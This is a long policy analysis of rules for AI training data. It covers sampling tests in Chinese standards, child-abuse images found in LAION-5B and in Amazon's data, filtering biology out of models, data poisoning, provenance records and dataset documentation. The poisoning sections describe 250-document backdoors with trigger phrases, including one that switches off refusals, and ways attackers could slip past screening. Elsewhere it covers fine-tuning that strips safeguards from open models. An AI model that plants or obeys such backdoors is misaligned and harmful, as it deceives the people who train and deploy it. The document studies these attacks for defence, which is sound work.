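At a 96% pass rate, a sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 harmful items. If it contains exactly 160, the best estimate of the harmful share of the whole dataset is 4%. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the harmful share and n is the sample size. Here it gives 0.6 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a random sample of 4,000 is about as informative for ten billion documents as for ten million.

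The table shows how often datasets with different amounts of harmful content would pass, if reviewers made no mistakes.

| True harmful share | Expected harmful items in 4,000 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

The test is good at catching datasets with 5% or more harmful content, but a dataset exactly at the limit passes about half the time. To catch such a dataset 95% of the time, lawmakers could lower the number of harmful items allowed in the sample from 160 to 139. Providers would then need data with somewhat less harmful content than the limit to be confident of passing.

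The source test is much less reliable, because the standard sets no minimum sample size. Suppose 8% of a website's pages are harmful. A provider who checks 20 pages will approve the site just over half the time, since one bad page in 20 is exactly 5%, which still passes. With 100 pages the chance falls to 18%, and with 1,000 it is close to zero.

The source limit and the 96% limit are also so close together that the filter needs to remove only a small share of the harmful content. Suppose a provider collects 100 million documents from sources where 4.9% of the content is harmful, which is within the source limit. To bring the share down to 4%, the filter has to remove about 940,000 of the 4.9 million harmful documents, or 19%, so even a filter that missed four out of every five would be enough.

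A large dataset can contain a lot of harmful material even if reviewers find none in a sample. If a share p of the documents is harmful, the chance of drawing 4,000 clean ones at random is (1 − p)^4000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.075%. A clean sample of that size is therefore good evidence that the harmful share is below 0.075%, but in a billion documents that could still be about 750,000. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one document in a million was harmful, reviewers would have to check about 3 million and find none harmful. At a minute per document, this would take one person about 25 working years, compared with under two weeks for 4,000.

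### Errors that a larger sample cannot fix

The standard counts "items" but never defines one. Suppose a library's books have 500 passages each, and a tenth of the books contain one hateful passage. If an item is a book, 10% of items are harmful and the library fails. If an item is a passage, only 0.02% are harmful and it passes. A provider free to choose the unit could therefore pick one that lets its dataset pass. A statute could prevent this by fixing the unit at, say, 500 words of text. It should also require the sample to match what the model trains on, because developers often repeat their best sources during training.

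The definition of a source is a similar problem. A developer that runs its own web crawl has to test every domain, but if it downloads the same pages from Common Crawl, it could treat the whole archive as one open dataset, and the worst domains would be averaged with the rest. The companion standard also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. Taken literally, this limits a developer to 100 sources per type, while a large web crawl covers millions of domains.

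Two reviewers may easily disagree about whether an article harms the national image, and the standard doesn't specify how many people should check each item or how to settle disagreements. Because harmful items are rare, reviewers can agree on most items by chance. Two reviewers who each marked a random 4% of items as harmful would agree on 92% of all items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect agreement. If two reviewers who each marked 4% of items as harmful agreed on 96% of all items, their kappa would be only 0.48.

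Reviewers and software both miss harmful items and flag harmless ones. Suppose a checker catches a share s of the harmful items and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If it reports a harmful share of q, the true share is (q − f)/(s − f). If reviewers catch only 60% of the harmful items and flag no harmless ones, they will report 3.6% for a dataset that is 6% harmful, and it will pass. If they instead catch every harmful item but also flag 4% of the harmless ones, they will report about 5% for a dataset that is only 1% harmful, and it will fail.

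Sampling error hardly matters in the software test. A tenth of a billion documents is 100 million, which gives a margin of error below 0.003 percentage points, so nearly all of the error comes from the software. The standard doesn't stop a provider from testing with the same classifier it used as a filter. Filtering has already removed everything that classifier flags as harmful, so the pass rate will be close to 100% however much harmful content remains.

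Classifiers also tend to do worse in languages with few training examples. Suppose one wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items in every language, but catches 70% of harmful items in Mandarin and 30% in Lao. A 98% pass rate in both languages would then mean that about 2.2% of the Mandarin items and 5.1% of the Lao items were harmful. The companion standard calls for separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language, but neither standard requires separate pass rates. If Lao made up 1% of the text, about 40 of the 4,000 sampled items would be in Lao. Even if all 40 were harmful, the dataset would still pass as long as no more than 3% of the rest were harmful.

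The 2024 document let a provider assess itself or hire an outside firm, and at least three senior people normally had to sign a self-assessment. But a provider that draws its own sample can redraw until it passes. If the true share of harmful content is 4.5%, one draw has a 7% chance of passing, and ten draws have about an even chance of producing at least one pass. A regulator could prevent this by having the provider submit a fixed list of its files, then picking the sample at random itself. It could also mix in items whose correct labels it already knows, to measure how often the checkers are wrong.

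### Whether the limit makes models safer

A numeric limit is a useful check on careless collection, mainly because other people can verify it, and also because the check takes little work. A duty to "take reasonable care" is hard for an inspector to verify, but a second team can draw another 4,000 items under the same rules and should get nearly the same answer.

But a provider can meet the limit without making its model safer. Take the 100 million documents with 4.9% harmful content again. The provider could add 22.5 million clean documents and remove nothing, which would bring the harmful share down to 4%. The model would still train on all 4.9 million harmful documents. The duty to filter everything forbids this, but the sampling test would not detect it. A better test of the filter would be to run known harmful documents through it and count how many it misses.

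Even honest filtering may not change the model much. Many entries on the Chinese list, such as discrimination and damage to reputations, resemble the toxic language that Ziosi and colleagues found filtering could not remove. Neither standard explains why its drafters chose 5%, 96% and 98%, or gives evidence that models trained within those limits behave better.

The limit also encourages providers to delete too much, because they can fail the test for leaving harmful content in but not for removing harmless content. In a billion documents, 4.9% of them harmful, a filter that wrongly removed 5% of the harmless ones would discard about 48 million. Histories of massacres and support forums for abuse victims would be especially vulnerable, because they share so much vocabulary with harmful material. The standard guards against overcaution in finished models, which may refuse no more than 5% of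 the test questions they should answer. A dataset rule could similarly require reviewers to sample the deleted material and report how much of it was harmless.

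## Content that a percentage limit cannot control

A percentage limit doesn't suit content that is illegal to hold at all, or that can do great damage in tiny amounts. A dataset of 5.8 billion images could pass the Chinese sampling test, which requires a 96% pass rate, while containing more than 200 million images of child sexual abuse. A small number of papers may contain the steps that matter most for a biological weapon, and an attacker can give a model a hidden behaviour with a few hundred planted documents.

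### Finding images of child abuse

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, an open collection of image links from the German non-profit LAION. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing the images with lists of known abuse images, looking for others that closely resembled the matches, and using classifiers to find further candidates. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers did not view the images but sent the matches to child-protection organisations in the US and Canada. The Canadian organisation confirmed those it could.

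404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside experts validated 1,008. Even if all 3,226 were abuse images, a random sample of 4,000 items from the dataset would have had about a 0.2% chance of containing one.

Searches like this rely on hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of confirmed abuse images, so anyone with a list can look for matches without opening a picture. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, produces similar codes for images that look alike, so it also finds resized or compressed copies. The searcher chooses how similar two codes must be to count as a match. A looser setting finds more altered copies but also flags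 more innocent pictures.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared cryptographic hashes of its images with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection groups, plus about 3,000 from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. The groups' hashes produced only 1,147 matches, so without Thiel's hashes LAION would have missed about half of the links it removed. Thiel probably found images that the groups' hashes did not match because his search had also used perceptual hashing.

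LAION overstates its evidence when it calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that this refutes claims of many thousands of links. The lists contain only images that somebody has found and reported, and Thiel had flagged almost a thousand more suspected links than LAION removed.

The cleaned version also left out about 65 million other items that a classifier rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords, or roughly 29,000 for every known abuse link. People who still had the old dataset needed to know what to delete, but a list of the 2,236 known abuse links would have helped offenders find the images. Because of the extra removals, people with the old dataset can instead compare the two versions and delete every difference without learning which links led to abuse images.

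Developers run similar searches on their own data. In 2025 Amazon flagged 1,098,047 images and videos that it had collected from the public web, removed them before training, and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quoted an NCMEC official who said that nothing could be done with the reports because Amazon had given almost no information about where the material came from. Amazon replied that it did not have this information and that it had deliberately used a loose setting for its search.

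Amazon later found, through human review, that 99.60% of the reports were false alarms, or about 250 for each real abuse image. It confirmed 4,376 items, withdrew the other reports and sent NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed items, which were evidently traceable.

The loose setting was sensible for cleaning the data, because losing a million innocent pictures out of billions hardly affects a developer, but it was bad for reporting, because police can't investigate a million false leads. A law should therefore let companies delete pictures on a loose match but require a person to check each match before the company reports it. The report should have to include the source address if the company has it. At ten seconds each, checking Amazon's 1.1 million matches would take one person about 3,000 hours. Amazon can afford that, though the work is distressing.

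The form for these reports caused further confusion. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that it had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked both for AI-generated abuse images and for real ones in training data. Amazon sent about 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 and says that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. But *The New York Times* presented them as part of a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistake.

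Other companies find this material too. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page records more than 12,000 other reports in 2025 in which companies said they had found abuse images in training data. The Star reports that Google and OpenAI had found and reported suspected abuse images, while Anthropic said it searches its training data but had not reported any from it. Thorn (2026), a non-profit that provides detection tools, names NudeNet as another open dataset that contained such images.

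### Searching and testing without breaking the law

Hash lists can't catch new abuse images, and removing every abuse image would not make a model safe. An image generator can combine what it learned from ordinary photographs of children with what it learned from adult pornography. A developer could respond by removing all pictures of children from the training data. Cretu and seven co-authors (2025) tested this idea, using "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in for abuse images. They found that current detectors could not remove every image of a child from a dataset. They also found that if even a small percentage of those images remained, a user could generate a child wearing glasses with only a few more attempts than on an unfiltered model.

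So developers also need to test whether the finished model will produce abuse images, and a successful test may itself create an illegal image. Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders face no such limit. Arkansas exempts this kind of testing from its law on possessing abuse images, but the exemption doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow federal exemption. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that prosecutors could also charge a company's chief executive, or a researcher who publishes a model, with facilitating abuse images that other people generate.

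The UK has gone furthest towards solving the testing problem. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimised for abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The Act also lets the Secretary of State permit chosen organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing.

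According to a document on the bill published by the Scottish Parliament (2026), testing is voluntary, a single UK authority will decide who may do it, and testers must follow mandatory safeguards. The UK government has also kept open the option of a new offence, punishable by a fine, for authorised testers who seriously break the safety conditions.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June. Before an organisation can rely on the testing defence, the defence must be in force, and ministers must have set out the details in regulations and authorised that organisation. This process is slow, but offenders could easily abuse a general exemption for anyone who claimed to be testing.

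The EU instead regulates the finished system. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate child abuse images, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A ban like this makes legal protection for testers more urgent, because it gives developers good reason to test whether their systems can generate such images.

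As introduced in the US Congress in July 2025, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting abuse images in training datasets. Unlike the state laws on frontier models, the bill expressly covers "data collectors", who prepare large amounts of data for training, as well as developers. Anyone who followed the framework would be protected from lawsuits over their search for these images, unless they had been reckless, grossly negligent or worse.

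The bill has some gaps. It protects against a "cause of action", which normally means a civil claim, so it might not stop a prosecutor. It applies only to data gathered with crawlers or scraping tools, so it would not cover a photo agency's archive. The data must also have been collected to train AI. Common Crawl could argue that the bill does not cover any of its datasets because it copies the web for many purposes.

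A stronger law would make the search compulsory. Anyone who publishes, sells or trains on a set of images would have to compare every file with current lists of known abuse images, using both perceptual and cryptographic hashes, and delete every match. Creators would have to repeat the search when the lists grew, for as long as they offered the dataset. The law should penalise people for failing to search, or for keeping an image after confirming that it was an abuse image, but not for missing an image that was on no list. The organisations that hold the lists would have to share them with small creators on reasonable terms, and the law would have to protect anyone who searched in the prescribed way.

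### Keeping dangerous biology out of a model

A similar ban on dangerous biology would do much more harm, because a paper on how a flu virus became able to spread between mammals is as useful to a vaccine developer as to a terrorist. But language model developers can leave such papers out of their training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested how well this works.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got the unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was 8.42% of the main training data. The strictest version deleted all the flagged documents. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept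 those it classified as harmless. This nearly halved the share removed in that stage, from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. Many of these questions could be answered correctly without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among four options. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

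The most important result is that filtered models resist tampering. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing subject, and safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, and the models were still substantially resistant. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the safeguards added after training, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is a strong argument for filtering the training data of any model whose weights the developer plans to publish, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

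Filtering training data works much less well when a model can look things up. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, an extra safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, reduced this problem. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

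O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person with a search engine could find the same text. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because today's models can search for dozens of papers, work out how they fit together and explain them to a beginner. The developer of a model with web access would also have to control what the model retrieves and how it uses the results.

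Each of these models also took only about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual formula, which is less than 1/4,000 of the threshold in the US state laws. None had been fine-tuned into a chatbot. The experiments don't rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing biology from neighbouring subjects that the filter left in.

### What filtering costs science, and who should have access

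The researchers found that filtering did not damage other abilities, but they left virology and medical genomics out of their general tests because those subjects overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. They did test school and college biology, which held up well. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the loss to virologists and vaccine developers, who stand to lose the most. The researchers also designed their filters to remove too much rather than too little. They expect better classifiers to reduce the loss, but a classifier can't determine whether a doctor or a terrorist will read a dual-use paper.

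Requiring every developer to filter out this material would therefore be a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise that takes advantage of the look-up problem. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then connect it to a database of that knowledge for trusted users only. This would work only if the company kept the weights on its own computers, because anyone with the weights could connect the model to their own database.

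Some datasets already have graded access too. Researchers must apply for access to the biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their keyword list. LAION's cleaned dataset is also restricted, and users must state their affiliation. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to publish the material that their filters removed. That was wise, because the documents a good filter rejects are a ready-made collection of dangerous material. A law that requires developers to keep rejected documents for inspection would also need to require secure storage.

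Collections deserve stricter control than the individual papers in them. The researchers note that the biology papers and test questions, along with similar material on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to assemble. They think gathering good data could be the main obstacle for someone trying to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge. A company that sold such a collection to anyone who asked would remove this obstacle.

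A law could leave published papers and ordinary genetic data open, because nobody can withdraw them and most biology depends on them. It could require sellers and hosts of concentrated dual-use collections to verify who each user is and what the data is for. For unpublished results of the most dangerous kind, approved researchers could run their analyses on a secure computer without taking a copy. The restrictions would also have to cover any model trained on the data; otherwise, an approved user could train one and publish the weights.

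This would still slow down legitimate work. Scientists without a university affiliation would find it hardest to prove who they were, and a delay of a few weeks could be serious during an outbreak. The law should set a deadline for decisions on access and give public-health laboratories immediate access in an emergency. It should also keep the controlled categories narrow, because if half of all virology data required a permit, people would share it informally, without any record of who had it.

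### Poisoned data

An attacker doesn't need to add much data to poison a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make very large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

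Researchers trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular trigger phrase, and behave normally otherwise. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

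For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A rule that permitted 4% of the tokens to be harmful would allow about 25,000 attacks of this size. The rule would also get weaker as datasets grew, because the same 250 documents would be a smaller share of the total. A reviewer might not even count the documents as harmful, because gibberish isn't one of the 31 risks on the Chinese list.

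When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger phrase. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker could get a job with one.

The study's main attack only made models produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Nobody in the study trained a model close to the size of today's largest ones, so lawmakers shouldn't write the number 250 into a statute. But they have little reason to assume that a large dataset will dilute the poison enough to make it harmless.

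Screening the data for harmful content is also insufficient, because training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*). *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor in small models once someone adds clean, contrasting data. Adding clean documents is an easy way to meet a percentage limit, but it could sometimes make the data more harmful.

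A law can more realistically require dataset creators and developers to protect the data from tampering. A dataset creator could publish a cryptographic hash of every file, and the developer could check before training that nothing had changed. LAION computed such hashes for its images in early 2023 to guard against someone replacing the picture behind a link with a false one, and later used the same hashes to find the abuse images. The law could also require companies to have a second person approve changes to fine-tuning data and to log who changed what.

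Integrity checks catch only changes made after someone has recorded the hashes. If an attacker posts 250 documents on an ordinary website and a crawler collects them, every hash will match. Testing the trained model may not help much, because a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, which the testers don't know. An inspector could test the screening with harmless planted documents, like the filter test suggested for the Chinese limit, but this would cover only the kinds of attack the inspector has thought of. The details of the screening should go to the inspector in confidence, since an attacker who knew them could practise evading it.

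### Choosing between the duties

Drafters can usually choose a suitable duty by asking whether a search can detect the content and whether anyone has a legitimate reason to use it. Known abuse images are detectable and have no place in a training set, so a ban with a duty to search for them makes sense. Dual-use biology is harder to detect and has many legitimate uses, which favours access controls. Poisoned data has no legitimate place in a product, but no search can reliably detect it, so a ban alone would achieve little and the law has to protect the data's integrity.

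The same questions apply to other kinds of content. A company can check its training data against lists of stolen passwords, much as it does with lists of abuse images, so a ban with a duty to search could work for passwords. Working malware is closer to biology, because security researchers need samples to build defences, so controlled access would suit it better.

Tests of the trained model should accompany all of these duties, but lawmakers shouldn't rely on them equally for every kind of content. They are most useful for biology, where testers know which questions to ask and can ask them again after fine-tuning the model or giving it a search tool. Tests for abuse images require legal permission of the kind the UK is setting up. A test that finds no backdoor is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

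A law that keeps a percentage limit for other harmful content should state that the allowance doesn't apply to any of these categories. Otherwise a company that had skipped the search for abuse images could cite its 96% pass rate as a defence.

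## Records and checks required of dataset creators

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, when, under what permission, and what people did to it afterwards. When an inspector finds an abuse image or a planted document in a dataset, somebody needs to know where it came from, what else came from the same place, and who has already trained a model on it. Amazon's first reports of abuse images were no use to investigators because they lacked this information.

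Three Chinese national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 set unusually detailed rules on these records. GB/T 45654, the source of the 5% and 96% limits, covers sourcing and labelling in outline. GB/T 45652 covers training data in more depth, and GB/T 45674 covers labelling. All three are formally recommendations. CSET's English versions of GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), translate 2024 drafts, and the labelling draft differs from the final Chinese text in important ways.

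### Collecting and buying data

Once a source passes the test for harmful content, the records that GB/T 45654 requires depend on how the provider got the data. The table combines these requirements with the checks in the standard's appendix, as CSET translates them.

| Origin of the data | Record | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Open dataset | Licence or written authorisation | 10% of the datasets |
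| Provider's own crawling or production | Time and source of collection | 1,000 items |
| Purchase | Contract, the supplier's commitments on source, quality and safety, and evidence for them | 10% of purchase records |
| Users' conversations | Each user's authorisation | 10% of the data or 1,000 items |

Every sampled item must pass. If a supplier can't give the required commitments and evidence, the provider must not use its data. The provider must also review what the supplier sends.

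A note in the standard requires a provider that downloads the images from a list of links, such as LAION-5B, to treat them as its own collection and keep its own records. This makes sense because the images may have changed since someone compiled the list.

Providers may not collect anything that others have expressly put off limits. Website owners usually do this with robots.txt, a small file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The checker examines 100 of the 1,000 sampled items for violations. But owners can change the file at any time, so today's version doesn't show whether a crawler broke the rules two years ago. A law should require crawler operators to save a copy of the file with each visit.

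Some of these samples are too small. If all 1,000 sampled items have collection records, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all items lack one. If the checker finds no violations in a sample of 100, the same confidence level only limits violations to under 3%, so in a billion pages, almost 30 million could have been taken against their owners' wishes. The purchase check is weaker still. If a provider has 30 suppliers and one has a worthless contract, a check of three contracts will find it only 10% of the time, although one person could read all 30 in a few days.

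Under GB/T 45652, SAMR (the State Administration for Market Regulation) also requires providers to attach the source to each training sample. The source is the address for a web page, the names of the dataset and the organisation for an outside dataset, and the service and a user identifier for a conversation. User identifiers create a privacy risk because the training data shows who said what. The standard recommends removing identifying details and separately storing the key that links the identifiers to real people. Both steps should be compulsory for any dataset that leaves the company.

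### Labelling and review

GB/T 45674, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), applies to whoever organises the labelling, so it covers labelling firms that offer no AI service of their own. CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft guide from a Chinese industry association, also addresses labelling firms directly.

The organiser must train its workers in the labelling rules, the software, data security and typical risks, and only those who then pass a test may start work. The organiser then assigns four roles. Labellers produce the examples, reviewers check them, arbitrators settle disagreements, and supervisors spot-check everyone's work. Nobody may both label and review on the same task. The stricter 2024 draft barred anyone from holding two roles on one task.

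When someone corrects a label, the organiser must record both versions, who made each, and when. The labelling software must also keep logs detailed enough to trace how people handled the data. If a vendor discovers that an attacker took a job as a labeller to poison the data, it can use these logs to remove everything that person touched and keep the rest. Separate reviewers also make such an attack harder, but a reviewer may not notice a harmless-looking trigger phrase, and two attackers could approve each other's work.

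The standard has different rules for ordinary examples, which teach a model to do tasks, and safety examples, which teach it to respond safely. A reviewer must approve every safety example, and the organiser must discard the batch if more than 5% fail. For ordinary examples, people only spot-check each batch, but a single piece of illegal content requires discarding the whole batch.

The rule for ordinary examples gives organisers a reason not to check thoroughly, because the standard sets no minimum size for the spot check. If ten dialogues in a batch of 10,000 contain illegal content, a check of 20 has a 2% chance of finding at least one, while a check of 1,000 has a 65% chance. A law should set a minimum and require someone outside the labelling team to draw the sample.

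The final standard recommends that safety examples make up at least 3% of labelled data, with at least 200 for each listed risk. The draft recommended 30% of fine-tuning labels. A foreign lawmaker working from the English text would use the draft's percentage, which is ten times the final one.

### Versions, removals and faulty releases

Developers need to know which version of a dataset they trained on, because creators keep adding, deleting and correcting items. GB/T 45652 requires providers to separate training data by batch and give each batch an identifier. If providers revise fine-tuning data over several rounds, they must also publish what they changed and when. The file hashes that guard against tampering would also let customers check which version they have, if the law made creators keep a list of hashes for each version.

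Providers must delete a person's information on request within a set time, after approving and logging the deletion. The standard recommends overwriting the data or destroying the disk so that nobody can recover it. For fine-tuning data, providers must also promptly delete temporary files left over from filtering, which would leave an inspector with no rejected material to sample. A better rule would require providers to keep a small random selection of the rejected material for a few months, excluding anything illegal to hold.

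Deleting an item from the master copy doesn't remove it from the copies customers already have, and GB/T 45652 doesn't require anyone to warn those customers. GB/T 45674 calls for a notification procedure for security incidents during labelling, but doesn't specify who should be notified.

Product recalls offer a good model for closing this serious gap. Within, say, 72 hours of confirming a serious fault, a vendor would have to send every customer the affected version numbers, the identifiers of the faulty items and a description of the fault. Creators of free datasets often don't know who has a copy, so in 2023 LAION could only appeal to the public. These creators could instead post notices at a fixed web address, which developers would have to check before each training run. A notice about abuse images should leave out the links, for the same reason that LAION never published its list.

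### European and international rules

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data-governance rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean data. They must also know where the data came from, state their assumptions, and look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

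Article 10 is mainly about whether data suits its purpose. The provider of a hiring system trained on one firm's past decisions could have a perfect record of every file and still fail because the firm had hired hardly any women. The Chinese record-keeping checks would not detect this problem. But Article 10 sets no sample sizes or pass marks, so two inspectors could easily reach different conclusions about the same dataset. It applies to the provider of the high-risk system, not to the company that sold the data or to most makers of general chatbots. Developers of general-purpose models must instead keep technical documentation for the authorities on where their training data came from and how they curated it.

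International standards in this area are voluntary. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with templates for describing datasets and models to the public. NIST plans to submit it as a proposal for an ISO/IEC standard. The draft distinguishes the benefits of a finished document from the benefits of writing it. To describe a dataset, staff must gather facts scattered across several teams, such as whether the dataset contains personal information. Gathering these facts helps the company even if nobody outside reads the result. Amironesei and Dunietz also acknowledge that more extensive documentation takes more time and money and can delay a release.

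### How completely creators fill in voluntary records

Lawmakers can adapt existing forms. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a datasheet's contents: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it should and shouldn't be used for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Data cards, from 2022, are a similar form for teams that work with the data.

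Datasheets and data cards are mostly ordinary prose, which takes a long time to write and is hard to compare by computer. Croissant, a newer format, puts much of the same information into fixed fields that software can read. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, began encouraging authors to use datasheets in 2021 and required them to state a licence from 2022. In 2025 it began requiring a Croissant file with each dataset, and in 2026 it also required Croissant's "responsible AI" fields, which include how people collected and labelled the data.

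Creators still leave out much of what an inspector would need. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets. Very few pages had more than half of the recommended information. Only 19% gave collection dates, and 2% described unsuitable uses. None listed errors found since release or explained what happened to older versions.

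*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers that introduced datasets and found information for an average of 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. An AI model did most of the reading, and people checked its work on 102 papers. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave collection dates. Creators are evidently much more willing to describe what a dataset is for than how they made it. The studies looked at different documents, so the higher overall figure doesn't prove that practice has improved.

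*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no licence file for 96.5% of 3,338 datasets, and no general description file for 34.7%. Many of these datasets do have a licence label on their web page, but *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that uploaders choose the labels, so a label may not match the data's legal status.

The design of a sharing site's form seems to make a large difference to what dataset creators document. Rondina and colleagues found licence information for every dataset they checked on OpenML and the UCI repository, but for only 48% on Hugging Face. They attribute such gaps to whether a site's form has a place for the information. A law should therefore prescribe specific fields, because a general duty to "document the data" would probably produce more descriptions of what the dataset is for.

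### A vendor's file

Suppose a vendor sells a developer two million labelled dialogues for fine-tuning a chatbot. The vendor could hand over a file like this one.

| Field | Vendor's entry | What a checker could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2.1, its release date and a hash of each file | Whether these are the files that the record describes |
| Contents | 1.2 million dialogues by paid workers, 500,000 by an AI model, 300,000 from a customer-service firm | The totals, but not whether each dialogue has the right tag |
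| Source | An identifier, date and source for every dialogue | Whether 1,000 random dialogues match work logs or purchase files |
| Permission | Workers' contracts, the firm's licence and its customers' consent | Whether the terms allow AI training, and whether the firm agrees that it made the sale |
| AI-generated part | Model, version, dates and prompts | Whether the model's provider billed the vendor for about that much text |
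| Labelling | Rulebook, test scores, and coded identities of labellers and reviewers | Whether anyone reviewed their own work |
| Screening | Methods used and number of dialogues removed | The harmful share in a fresh sample |
| Changes | 4,100 deletions and 12,000 corrected labels since version 2.0 | Whether a comparison of the two versions gives the same numbers |
| Removals and faults | Contact address, log of requests and customer list | Whether the vendor responds to a test request |

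At five minutes each, tracing 1,000 dialogues would take one person about two weeks. Around 150 would come from the customer-service firm. If 12 of those matched nothing in the purchase files, the best estimate would be that 24,000 of the 300,000 bought dialogues have no known origin, with a likely range of 11,000 to 37,000. The developer could leave out the bought dialogues until the vendor explained the problem, and train on the rest. A rule like China's, which requires every sampled item to pass, would reject all two million dialogues.

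The checker should also compare the file with records the vendor keeps for other reasons, such as payroll. If a dialogue takes ten minutes to write, 1.2 million of them take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year. If payroll shows 20 people working for six months, each dialogue took about a minute, and the workers probably pasted in text from a chatbot. The checker can also use payroll to find out whether two coded identities belong to the same person.

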